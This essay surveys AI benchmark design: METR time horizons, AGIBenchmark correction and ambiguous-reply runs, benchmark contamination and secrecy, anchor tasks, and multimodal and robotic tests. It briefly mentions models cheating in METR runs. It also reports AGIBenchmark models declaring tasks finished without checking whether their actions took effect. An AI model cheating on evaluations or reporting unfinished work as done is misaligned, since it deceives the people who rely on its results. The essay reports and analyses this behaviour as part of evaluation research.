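1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
2. The model attempts each task six times without human help, and a program scores the result. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated.
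3. A statistician fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

There are usually about four human attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get a usable measurement and relied on an expert's figure. The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b × log₂ t)))

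Here t is the human time, a reflects the model's capability, and b sets how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is 50% when a equals b × log₂ t, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b).

GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it had even odds of completing a task of that length. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. GPT-5 would then have a one-in-three chance on a task twice that long and an 80% chance on a 34-minute task.

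On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So it doesn't have an even chance of success on each task of that length. An employer would want to know in advance which tasks fall into each group, but the horizon doesn't show this.

GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works before it needs help. METR points out that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task in METR's sense is one where each step depends on what came before, such as debugging a complex program. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

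METR's time horizon measures what a model can do alone, since nobody helps it during a run, but only on tasks with complete instructions and clear criteria for success. METR doesn't also run the same tasks with a helper, so the time horizon doesn't measure how much worse the model performs without help.

### When models outrun the longest tasks

Time horizons have grown from minutes to days in a few years. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the rate from 2019 to 2025 at just under two doublings a year. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and covers much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

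| Model | Time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About a working week | Faisal |

METR had to add longer tasks because the old suite was nearly saturated. If a model completes almost every task, the tester can't locate its time horizon, the task length at which it would fail half the time. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that spring, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%,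 while those of earlier models changed less.

Longer tasks will solve this problem only for a while. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year, so by late 2027 the suite would need tasks that take a person ten working weeks. Four human attempts at one such task would take forty weeks of expert time. METR has already had to compromise. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

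ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon would become 17 or 92 hours. The growth rate is therefore much better established than any single horizon, unless the errors in human times are different for the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule that out, because METR may have hired better people for the harder tasks.

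The same proportional increase in task length doesn't always mean the same amount of progress, though. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring covered the whole result rather than just what a program could check. METR compares its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

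Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, he put the time horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Those ratios are shaky because the tasks and scoring differ and METR did not measure the longer horizons directly. But the direction of the gap agrees with METR's own findings.

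### Corrections and unconfirmed actions

METR changes the task and keeps the conditions the same, while *AGIBenchmark* (November 2026) does the reverse. It has 24 tasks, each from a different family, ranging from booking a rail trip to matching invoices and repairing software. Fifteen open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) attempted all of them with the same tools and limits. A program decided whether a model had reached the goal by checking the final state and ignoring the model's own account of what it had done. For the rail trip, it checked that there was exactly one valid ticket each way and a hotel within budget.

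Each model did all 24 tasks twice, once in the ordinary way and once with a correction partway through. It also did 12 of them twice more, both times with an ambiguous reply to one of its actions. That makes 72 runs per model and 1,080 in total.

| Condition | Runs | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all 24 tasks | 360 | 129 (36%) |
| With a correction, all 24 tasks | 360 | 97 (27%) |
| Ordinary, the 12 tasks used for ambiguous replies | 180 | 70 (39%) |
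| Ambiguous reply, action had taken effect | 180 | 67 (37%) |
| Ambiguous reply, action had not taken effect | 180 | 14 (8%) |

Two of the models completed 22 of the 24 ordinary tasks, and three completed none. One of those three failed mostly because the harness couldn't read the format of the model's commands.

In the correction runs, the model started with one outdated piece of information, such as the wrong date for a conference. When it first used that information, it received a notice of what had changed. The final goal was the same as in the ordinary run, and any solution based on the old information failed. In 52 of the 360 pairs of runs, the model succeeded in the ordinary run but failed in the correction run. The reverse happened in 20 pairs.

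Some of these changes must be due to luck, since each model did each task only once per condition. The net loss of 32 successes measures the correction's effect better than the 52 failures do. The effect also depended on the task. On the three software tasks, seven runs improved and one got worse. On those tasks, the notice arrived after the model had started changing the code, so it may have prompted a useful second look.

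The ambiguous replies tested whether models check their own actions. The first time a model tried an action such as issuing a refund, the system gave an unclear reply such as "pending". The refund had gone through in half of the runs, but the reply was the same either way. Always retrying would therefore pay some customers twice, and never retrying would leave some unpaid. A model can avoid both errors by looking up the order before deciding whether to retry.

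The ambiguous reply came up in 310 runs. The model successfully checked the state first in only 63 of them and successfully repeated the action first in 12. In the remaining 235 it did neither, and most of those runs ended with the model submitting its work as finished. The action had taken effect in 119 of the 235 runs, and 52 of those succeeded anyway. The other 116, where it had not taken effect, all failed.

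The two best models each completed 11 of the 12 tasks in the ordinary runs, but when a reply was ambiguous, one completed only 11 of 24 runs and the other 12. A test in which the action always went through would have missed this weakness almost entirely. A test with a helpful supervisor might also have missed it, because the supervisor would have noticed the missing refund.

These results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. None of the fifteen models was a leading closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and the largest had about 35 billion parameters. The tasks are synthetic, with invented companies and simplified software, and no people attempted them for comparison. Every correction came with an explicit notice, and most arrived before the model had done anything it would have to undo. The original analysis plan did not include the comparison between actions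 that had and hadn't taken effect, although a gap of 67 to 14 is too large to dismiss for that reason. The experiment would be easy to repeat with stronger models and several runs per task.

### Can a test with a set goal show self-direction?

One could object that these tests measure obedience. METR and *AGIBenchmark* set the goal and the criteria for success in advance, so the model never has to decide what is worth doing. Even in tests where an agent runs a business for months, its instructions are usually to make money.

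That description of these tests is mostly right. But most employees also work towards goals that someone else chose, and we still call them autonomous if they work out how to reach those goals without supervision. The charter's phrase about economically valuable work requires no more autonomy than this.

Some jobs require a person to decide what to work on. The head of a laboratory, for instance, has to find a question worth answering. This is Hawkins's high-agency level, and a test can include it if the tester sets a broad aim and lets people judge the result. In one such task in METR's November update, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score them. There is no answer key, so the model has to decide what is worth measuring. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider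 any of the designs useful. But Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

Models also did worse than people at another new METR task, scoring philosophical arguments. This is evidence of weak judgment but hardly of weak autonomy, because the task is fully specified. To measure autonomy, a tester has to distinguish the two, for instance by also asking models to build an evaluation that a researcher has already designed. If they build it well but can't design a good one themselves, they lack the ability to choose a worthwhile problem.

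Only a few tasks like this exist so far, and judges may disagree about what is useful. A tester could at least give human researchers the same vague brief, then have the judges score both sets of designs without knowing who wrote them.

A system could be more independent still and pursue aims that nobody gave it. A tester could leave it alone with a budget for a month and see what it did, but scoring the result would require a standard for what was worth doing. If the system spent the month writing poems, it would be self-directed, but an employer probably wouldn't count that as a month's work. A benchmark for AGI can reasonably leave this kind of independence out.

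## Can a benchmark be public, stay current and still resist memorisation?

METR had to write longer tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. When a test's tasks are public, they can end up in models' training data, so a rising score doesn't show how much is due to improved ability and how much to memorisation.

### How fixed tests wear out

For about 18 months, AI companies used SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of programming ability. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the model gets the code and a description of what is wrong, and it passes if its fix satisfies tests that it can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark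 and advised other developers to do the same.

The best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. One set of tests accepted only programs with a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%.

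GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't mention, but the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem. All three reproduced parts of some descriptions or fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID. GPT-5 had the solutions while it asked the questions, so it could have revealed some of them, though a second model checked for this. The experiment shows that all three models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. Epoch AI also labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

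OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has 1,865 longer tasks from public, held-out and commercial code, according to Tessl, a software company. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken (27% in one review and 34% in another), and withdrew the recommendation. Even by the lower figure, a model that solved only sound tasks could have scored at most 73%, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. Some of these had lax tests that accepted incomplete fixes, but by either review's count there were too few to explain the whole excess. The model presumably also guessed or remembered some requirements that other broken tasks left unstated.

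FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard maths problems, became saturated even though nearly all of it was secret. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score was 2% in late 2024, before o3 raised it to 24%, and 40.7% a year later. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports a score of 94% by September 2026. That month GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, the hardest part, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Most of this rise probably reflects real progress, because models have also proved new theorems, which they can't have memorised.

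A secret test can also lose value when its public examples resemble the hidden tasks too closely. ARC Prize's software gives models the coloured grids as arrays of numbers and doesn't mention ARC or colours. Yet *ARC Prize 2025* quotes Gemini 3 Deep Think reasoning about "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC's public materials assign to those numbers. The model had evidently trained on a lot of ARC data. This fits the suspicion that practice on similar puzzles had raised models' scores, though it doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles, and ARC Prize couldn't tell how much the familiarity helped.

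### Ways to keep the tasks new

The simplest remedy is to use questions newer than the model's training data. LiveBench does this by drawing on recent competitions, papers and news. LiveCodeBench records when each programming problem appeared, so a tester can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training ended. LiveCodeBench reports that a DeepSeek model did much worse on problems published from September 2023 onwards, around when its training data ended.

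OpenAI made a similar comparison with ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It built a second version from flaws of the previous three months and reported the scores in *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Original ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Memorisation could explain part of the fall, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. To separate these explanations, a tester could give both versions to a model trained before any of the flaws became public. If its score fell just as much, greater difficulty would explain the fall. Either way, Astra is well ahead of Sol on both versions. Dated questions don't stay new, so someone has to keep collecting them.

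First Proof (2026), a test of research mathematics, uses new problems for each round and publishes everything afterwards, including the AI systems' solutions and the referees' reports. Outsiders can check the whole test, but only after the systems have attempted the problems. In October, five systems had 24 hours each to work on ten problems. The best, an academic harness called ProofCouncil that runs on Astra, solved nine. Thirty experts marked the solutions, meeting for two days.

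Another approach is to write questions that current models get wrong. On Dynabench, a platform launched by Facebook's AI researchers in 2020, a person writes a question, sees the model's answer at once and keeps trying until the model makes a mistake. Other people then check that the answer is wrong. In Adversarial NLI, an earlier, similar project, confirmed mistakes fell from about 18% of attempts against the first model to about 8% against a stronger one. So each usable question takes more attempts to write as models improve.

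Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions with wrong official answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong official answers, and a model fails all of these but only a tenth of the other 950. The tester keeps 145 questions, and about a third of them have wrong answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions published in 2025, kept only questions that leading models had failed. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence. The exam's organisers estimated the rate of expert disagreement in a similar subset at about 18%.

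Software can produce new versions of a question much more cheaply. GSM-Symbolic, a paper from Apple, turned school maths problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Among the 2024 models tested, Google's small Gemma 2 fell from 87% to about 79%, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Changing these details is a good check on whether a model has memorised particular answers, but a model that has learned the template will still do well.

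Matches between systems need no answer key, and the opponents get stronger as the field does. In the final of the first chess tournament at Google's Kaggle Game Arena, in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to nil. But a win shows only that one player is better than another, and both may be poor. Chess is also well documented, so at least the openings are likely to be in the training data.

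Metaculus's contests avoid leaks by asking about future events, but the results take a long time to arrive and are noisy. In the contest for the last quarter of 2024, professional forecasters scored about nine points per question more than a team of the best bots, but after 96 questions the 95% confidence interval for the difference still included zero. That result is too old to describe current bots, but noise is still a problem.

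Unsolved problems don't have answers to leak either. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Each is stated in the proof-checking language Lean, and AI systems have to prove or disprove it within a fixed budget. There is no meaningful human baseline because no one had solved any of the problems, and each one stops being a useful test once someone publishes a solution.

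Burnham argued in May that the classic reasoning benchmark was finished. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises the argument: new benchmarks must do without at least one of four conveniences, which are text-only tasks, short tasks, easy marking and human experts who still outperform AI. First Proof did without easy marking, and the Erdős problems do without experts who outperform AI.

### Comparing scores from different editions

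First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in the previous round. The best result in June was "six or seven" out of ten, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). But the October problems were new, so some of the improvement may have come from an easier set.

Exam boards deal with this by repeating some questions, called anchor tasks, in successive editions. For example, model X might take the 2026 edition of a benchmark and model Y the 2027 edition, with the same 20 secret anchor tasks in both.

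| Model | Score on its own edition | Anchor tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| X (2026) | 60% | 10 of 20 |
| Y (2027) | 60% | 14 of 20 |

The overall scores are equal, but Y did better on the anchor tasks, which both models faced, so the 2027 edition is probably harder. Odds of success give an estimate of how Y would have scored on the 2026 edition. X solved as many anchor tasks as it failed, so its odds were 1 to 1. Y's were 14 to 6, which is 2.33 times as high. X's odds on the whole 2026 edition were 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If Y has the same advantage on the other tasks, its odds on that edition would be 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5 to 1, or a score of about 78%.

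Twenty anchor tasks are too few for much confidence in that estimate, since two equally good models would differ by four or more tasks about a quarter of the time. The anchor tasks are also the oldest in the benchmark and so the most likely to have leaked. If Y had memorised three of them and could solve only 11 without memorisation, correcting for this would lower its estimated score from 78% to 65%. The tester can replace a few anchor tasks each year, so that each edition overlaps with the next, but the errors then accumulate from one edition to the next.

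Correcting a benchmark creates the same difficulty as refreshing it. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. If models got no credit on those problems, a score of 40.7% on the original set would mean they had solved about 61% of the sound ones. Epoch released a corrected version in June, so part of the apparent jump from 40.7% to 94% may come from better questions.

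### What secrecy costs

FrontierMath's errors lasted so long partly because few people could look for them. Early on, Epoch AI reviewed a random sample a second time and estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. By the time of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Only 12 problems in the new version are public.

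Publishing the tasks wouldn't have guaranteed that anyone found the errors, though. SWE-bench Verified was public for all 18 months that it served as a standard test, but it took a paid team to establish how bad the problem was. Publishing tasks lets outsiders check them, but checking hard tasks carefully is expensive, whoever does it. AI models are making it cheaper, and both Epoch and OpenAI used them in their latest reviews.

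Secrecy can also give one company an advantage over its rivals. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch should have been more open with the mathematicians. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. That version was a different model with less computing power, and Epoch used a different selection of problems, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had misused its access.

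A company that promises not to train on the problems still has some advantage, because it can use them to decide which version of a model to release. A set of problems that the company never sees is a better safeguard. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 non-public problems in that tier, while Epoch held back the other 20. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, or 40 of 41 problems. Even if all seven problems that Epoch removed came from the held-back group, Astra must have solved at least 12 of the remaining 13, so special access can't explain its score.

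*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025), a study of the chatbot-voting site LMArena, found that a few large companies could test many unreleased models privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, and that training on such data could more than double a model's win rate on a related test.

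LMArena replied that any developer could test unreleased models, and that a released model's rating depends on new votes, so the effect of a lucky result soon fades. It also pointed out that the related test was a fixed set of questions marked by an AI model, not the live leaderboard.

New votes would correct for luck, but not for a company choosing the variant whose style voters like most. If 27 equally good variants each had a typical rating error of 10 points, the top-rated one would look about 20 points better than it was, and new votes would correct that. But the Llama 4 model that reached second place was an experimental chat version, and the version Meta released ranked about 30 places lower. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Publishing the result of every private test would also show how many attempts a company had made.

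### Public, semi-private and private tasks

ARC Prize's compromise is to divide its tasks into layers with different degrees of secrecy. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the second version of its puzzles has three main sets:

- **Public:** 400 training tasks that anyone can study, which show the format and the basic knowledge that the puzzles assume.
- **Semi-private:** 120 unpublished tasks for testing commercial models. These models run on their makers' servers, so the tasks leave ARC Prize's control and could leak.
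- **Private:** 120 tasks for the final scores in the annual competition. Teams submit programs that run offline, so these tasks never leave.

In 2025, 1,455 teams entered. The winning program cost about $0.20 per task, and anyone can now inspect and rerun it. Outsiders can't read the private puzzles, but ordinary people solved each one, which is evidence that the puzzles are sound. Such evidence is harder to get for FrontierMath, because few people can solve its problems.

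The main gap in this arrangement is that the strongest commercial models are never tested on the private set, because their makers won't hand them over. Their scores come from the semi-private set, where ARC Prize has to trust the companies not to keep the tasks. Splitting the tasks into layers also doesn't help with bad marking, as in SWE-bench Pro, or with training on similar puzzles.

A task can't be both public and protected from memorisation, but a benchmark's maintainers can keep each task secret while it is used for scoring and publish it afterwards. This requires a steady supply of new tasks and someone to choose them.

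### Who decides which tasks get in?

BIG-bench, a project led by Google researchers, let anyone submit a task on the code-sharing site GitHub, where reviewers discussed it in public. The 2022 paper describes 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, on subjects from chess to social bias. A small team would have produced a far less varied set. But the tasks reflected who volunteered and what interested them, so they weren't a representative sample of what people do.

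Like those of other open benchmarks, BIG-bench's tasks could end up in models' training data. Every file contained a marker that developers could use to filter the tasks out, but OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data by accident, and left the benchmark out of its published results. The marker works only if every developer looks for it and every copy of a task keeps it.

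In March 2026 Google DeepMind instead launched a contest to get tests for the five faculties that most lacked them. Entrants had a month to build tests on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions. Google offered $200,000 in prizes: $10,000 for each of the top two entries for each faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. It scheduled the results for 1 June.

A contest like this can attract good ideas from people outside the large companies, and judges can reject tasks with obvious faults. But DeepMind had already chosen the five categories from its own framework, so entrants could influence how to test attention but not whether to include it. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't have to use the winning tests.

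## Must a test of general intelligence include sight, sound and physical action?

Anyone designing an AGI test has to decide whether a system that only reads and writes may take it. The coffee test requires a robot, a law exam requires only text, and ARC Prize gives models its coloured puzzles as grids of numbers.

### Three positions

Morris and colleagues require only mental tasks for AGI, though they think physical skill makes a system more general. They allow that a system may need a body to learn some things about the world, but the body would then be a means of building AGI rather than part of the test. They also point out that robots lag behind other AI. That would make a physical requirement inconvenient, but it doesn't show that the requirement would be wrong. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that physical tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones, so leaving them out is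 a judgment about which tasks are valuable.

Hendrycks and colleagues count seeing and hearing as part of general intelligence, but not motor skill or touch. Sight and hearing each make up a tenth of their score, so a text-only system could get at most 80%. They leave out motor skill because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The exclusion isn't complete, since their scheme also covers how fast a system moves a mouse pointer and whether it can hum along to a beat.

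In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that a tester has to put the system in an environment with objects and people. ("Tong" is the Chinese character for "general".) In their household examples, an AI might come across a crying baby, or a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside spilled coffee, without having been told what to do about either. In one proposed test, a cup stands dangerously close to the edge of a table, and the tester records whether the system moves it. The full result gives a separate numerical level for vision, language, reasoning, motor skill, learning and values.

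In a written test, a tester who writes "there is a cup near the edge of the table" has already done the hard part, which is picking the cup out of everything in the room. This is a reason to test systems in a scene, but they don't need a physical body for that, and Peng and colleagues accept a virtual one. They would even have the test platform supply any ability the system lacks, through what they call an adapter. If the adapter does the walking and grasping, the test no longer measures motor skill, and the disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues becomes quite small. The Total Turing Test, an older idea that *React to This (RTT)* (2025) describes, is much stricter because it requires a machine to do everything a real person can do in the physical world.

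### When the tester does the seeing

Leading models did better at Raven's matrices when testers described the patterns in words, and format matters even more for some other puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 480 puzzles that resemble the first ARC puzzles but are easier. Each model received every puzzle once as grids of numbers and once as images.

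| Test-taker | Numbers | Images | Images, with programming tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | Not tested | 73.0% | Not tested |

Accuracy alone overstated o3's abstract reasoning when puzzles were given as numbers and understated it when they were given as images. o3 scored slightly higher than people with numbers and very poorly with images, but the models also had to state the rule behind each puzzle. With images, they often stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid, partly because they misjudged its size. With numbers, they sometimes relied on an unintended pattern. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, which a person looking at the picture would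 never see.

The gap between text and image scores goes back to at least 2023. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), GPT-4 solved 69% of 48 very simple puzzles as text, while GPT-4V, its version with vision, solved 23% of them as images. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) also found that simply turning ARC grids into pictures lowered scores. The models tested in both papers are now old, and newer ones may have closed much of the gap.

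Testing reasoning through text is fine, as long as the tester doesn't describe the result as a comparison with people who took the test visually. Running both the text and visual versions is better, since the difference in scores shows how much of a failure is due to perception.

### Does the question need its picture?

The opposite mistake is to call a test multimodal just because its questions come with pictures. For example, a model can correctly answer "Which organ pumps blood?" without using the accompanying diagram of the body.

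The simplest way to check whether a test requires sight is to remove the pictures and run it again. *MMGist* (2026) did this for several popular benchmarks, taking eight answers to each question. Models still got 66.7% on AI2D, which covers science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers university subjects. They could answer some questions from the wording or from general knowledge. Some of the correct answers must also have been lucky guesses. If every question had four options, a model that knew 35% of the answers from the text and guessed the rest would score about 51%.

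Other benchmarks depend more on their images. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 45% to 20% without the images. GPT-5 Mini fell from 21% to 10%, and a fair number of the 60 questions it still got right had enough clues in the text to be answered without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered models' scores by 34 to 61 percentage points on the basic version of the questions.

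*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, adds a check in which the model gets the image and the possible answers but not the question. If the model still does well, the answer options contain clues to the correct one. A tester can also ask the same question about two similar pictures that have different correct answers, so a model that ignores the pictures will get at least one wrong.

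### Services, media and conversation

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 300 tasks in one harness. In 161 of them, the agent works with software services, for example to schedule something or check financial compliance. Another 101 involve media: 52 use video, 22 use documents and images, and 27 require the agent to write code for something visual, such as a web page or an animation. The other 38 are conversations with a simulated client who reveals the important facts gradually, so the agent has to ask good questions.

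Fourteen models took the service and conversation tasks, and the nine that accept images also took the media tasks. Each model attempted each of its tasks three times. An attempt passed if it scored above 75%, and breaking a safety rule reduced the score to zero. The table shows the share of tasks that each of five models passed on all three attempts.

| Model | Services | Conversation | Video | Documents and images | Visual code |
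|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.8% | 68.4% | 15.4% | 45.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.2% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 54.5% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 65.8% | 3.8% | 40.9% | 18.5% |
| MiMo V2 Omni | 52.2% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.6% | 39.5% | 13.5% | 9.1% | 22.2% |

The video tasks were by far the hardest. The nine models averaged 10.7% on them, and even the best model passed only eight of the 52 on every attempt. The models may have been poor at interpreting video, or the tasks may have been harder in other ways. Giving the models a careful written account of each video would help to show which.

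### A simulated home

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on what children learn to do before the age of six. Seventeen models each controlled a virtual person in a simulated home. The eight kinds of task were counting objects, choosing gifts, building with blocks, doing jigsaws, finding out what buttons do, setting tables, tidying rooms and packing bags. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average score, 24.5 out of 100.

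For six of the eight tasks, the model received three camera views and a written list of nearby objects with their names, colours and positions. It moved by choosing ready-made actions such as "move and pick up". The software therefore handled much of the perception and nearly all of the motor control, yet these six tasks had the worst scores. No model scored above 12.5 for building blocks or 8 for jigsaws. The two tasks without the list, counting and choosing gifts, had the best scores, up to 54 and 69 respectively. Both required only an answer in words, but so did the button task, where the model had to press the buttons to learn what they did and the best score was 5.

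Poor vision and motor control therefore can't explain most of these failures. The models seem to have had trouble working out what to do in a space and in what order, though an awkward interface could also be the cause. Zhang and colleagues didn't test people, because they assumed people could do such tasks reliably. That assumption is plausible for setting a real table, but it's less obvious that people could reliably set one by typing commands.

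*TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger platform that the same research institute has since built, with 115 indoor scenes and a virtual town. In one of its tests, an agent talks to guests, explores a room and works out a seating plan. All ten models did worst on guests' preferences that depended on the physical room. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best overall, scored 40.6 on these, 56.2 on preferences about whom to sit with and 85.7 on avoiding conflicts between guests.

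### Forty tasks with real robots

Shi, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy*, used two real robots, an arm at a table and a wheeled robot that moved around indoors. Each robot had three attempts at each of 20 tasks. The easiest tasks were purely physical, such as picking something up and putting it down. The hardest combined spoken requests, web services, household devices and physical work. For instance, if someone says they feel cold and want a bottle of water, the system may have to turn up the heating and fetch the bottle.

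OmniAct uses a general AI model for planning and separate programs to move the robot. Another model checks camera images from time to time and stops the robot if something has gone wrong, so that the planner can try again. On the hardest tasks, OmniAct completed about 80% of the individual steps with both a robot arm and a wheeled robot. It completed the whole task in 50.0% of runs with the arm and 54.2% with the wheeled robot. Three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, would give about the same rate.

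The best rival methods completed 43.8% and 37.5% of the hardest tasks. Each robot had only eight such tasks, or 24 runs, so the difference for the arm was one or two runs. The difference in completed steps was larger, at about 20 percentage points.

### Does skill in one medium predict skill in another?

Across the nine models that took both the service tasks and the media tasks, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.83. This suggests that text-based performance does help predict how models rank on media tasks, although Ye and colleagues conclude that skill with media is "not predictable from text-based performance". But the service scores don't predict what share of the media tasks a model will pass. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 71% of the service tasks every time but only 25% of the media tasks.

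Within the media tasks, the pattern is much weaker. The rank correlation between video and document tasks is only about 0.3, and Kimi K2.5 was joint third on video but last on documents. Much of this could be chance, though, because there are so few tasks of each kind.

The household results are mixed too. Models that chose better gifts also tended to be better at tidying rooms (a rank correlation of about 0.7), but if anything they were slightly worse at jigsaws. The jigsaw result probably means little, because all the scores were between 4.5 and 8. The robot trial gives a clearer warning. RoboBrain2, a model built for robots, had led several established benchmarks for planning physical tasks, but it did badly here. It often produced malformed commands for the web services and devices, and lost track of what it had already done.

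*The Trinity* (October 2026) makes the best case that different tasks depend on shared abilities. It argues that a grid game and a maze robot both require accurate perception and keeping track of what has changed. Its system improved the harness around a fixed model by practising on 28 benchmarks, and the average score on 18 others then rose by 26 points. Two of those 18 were real-world physical tasks. This transfer is impressive, but the average could hide a small gain on those two.

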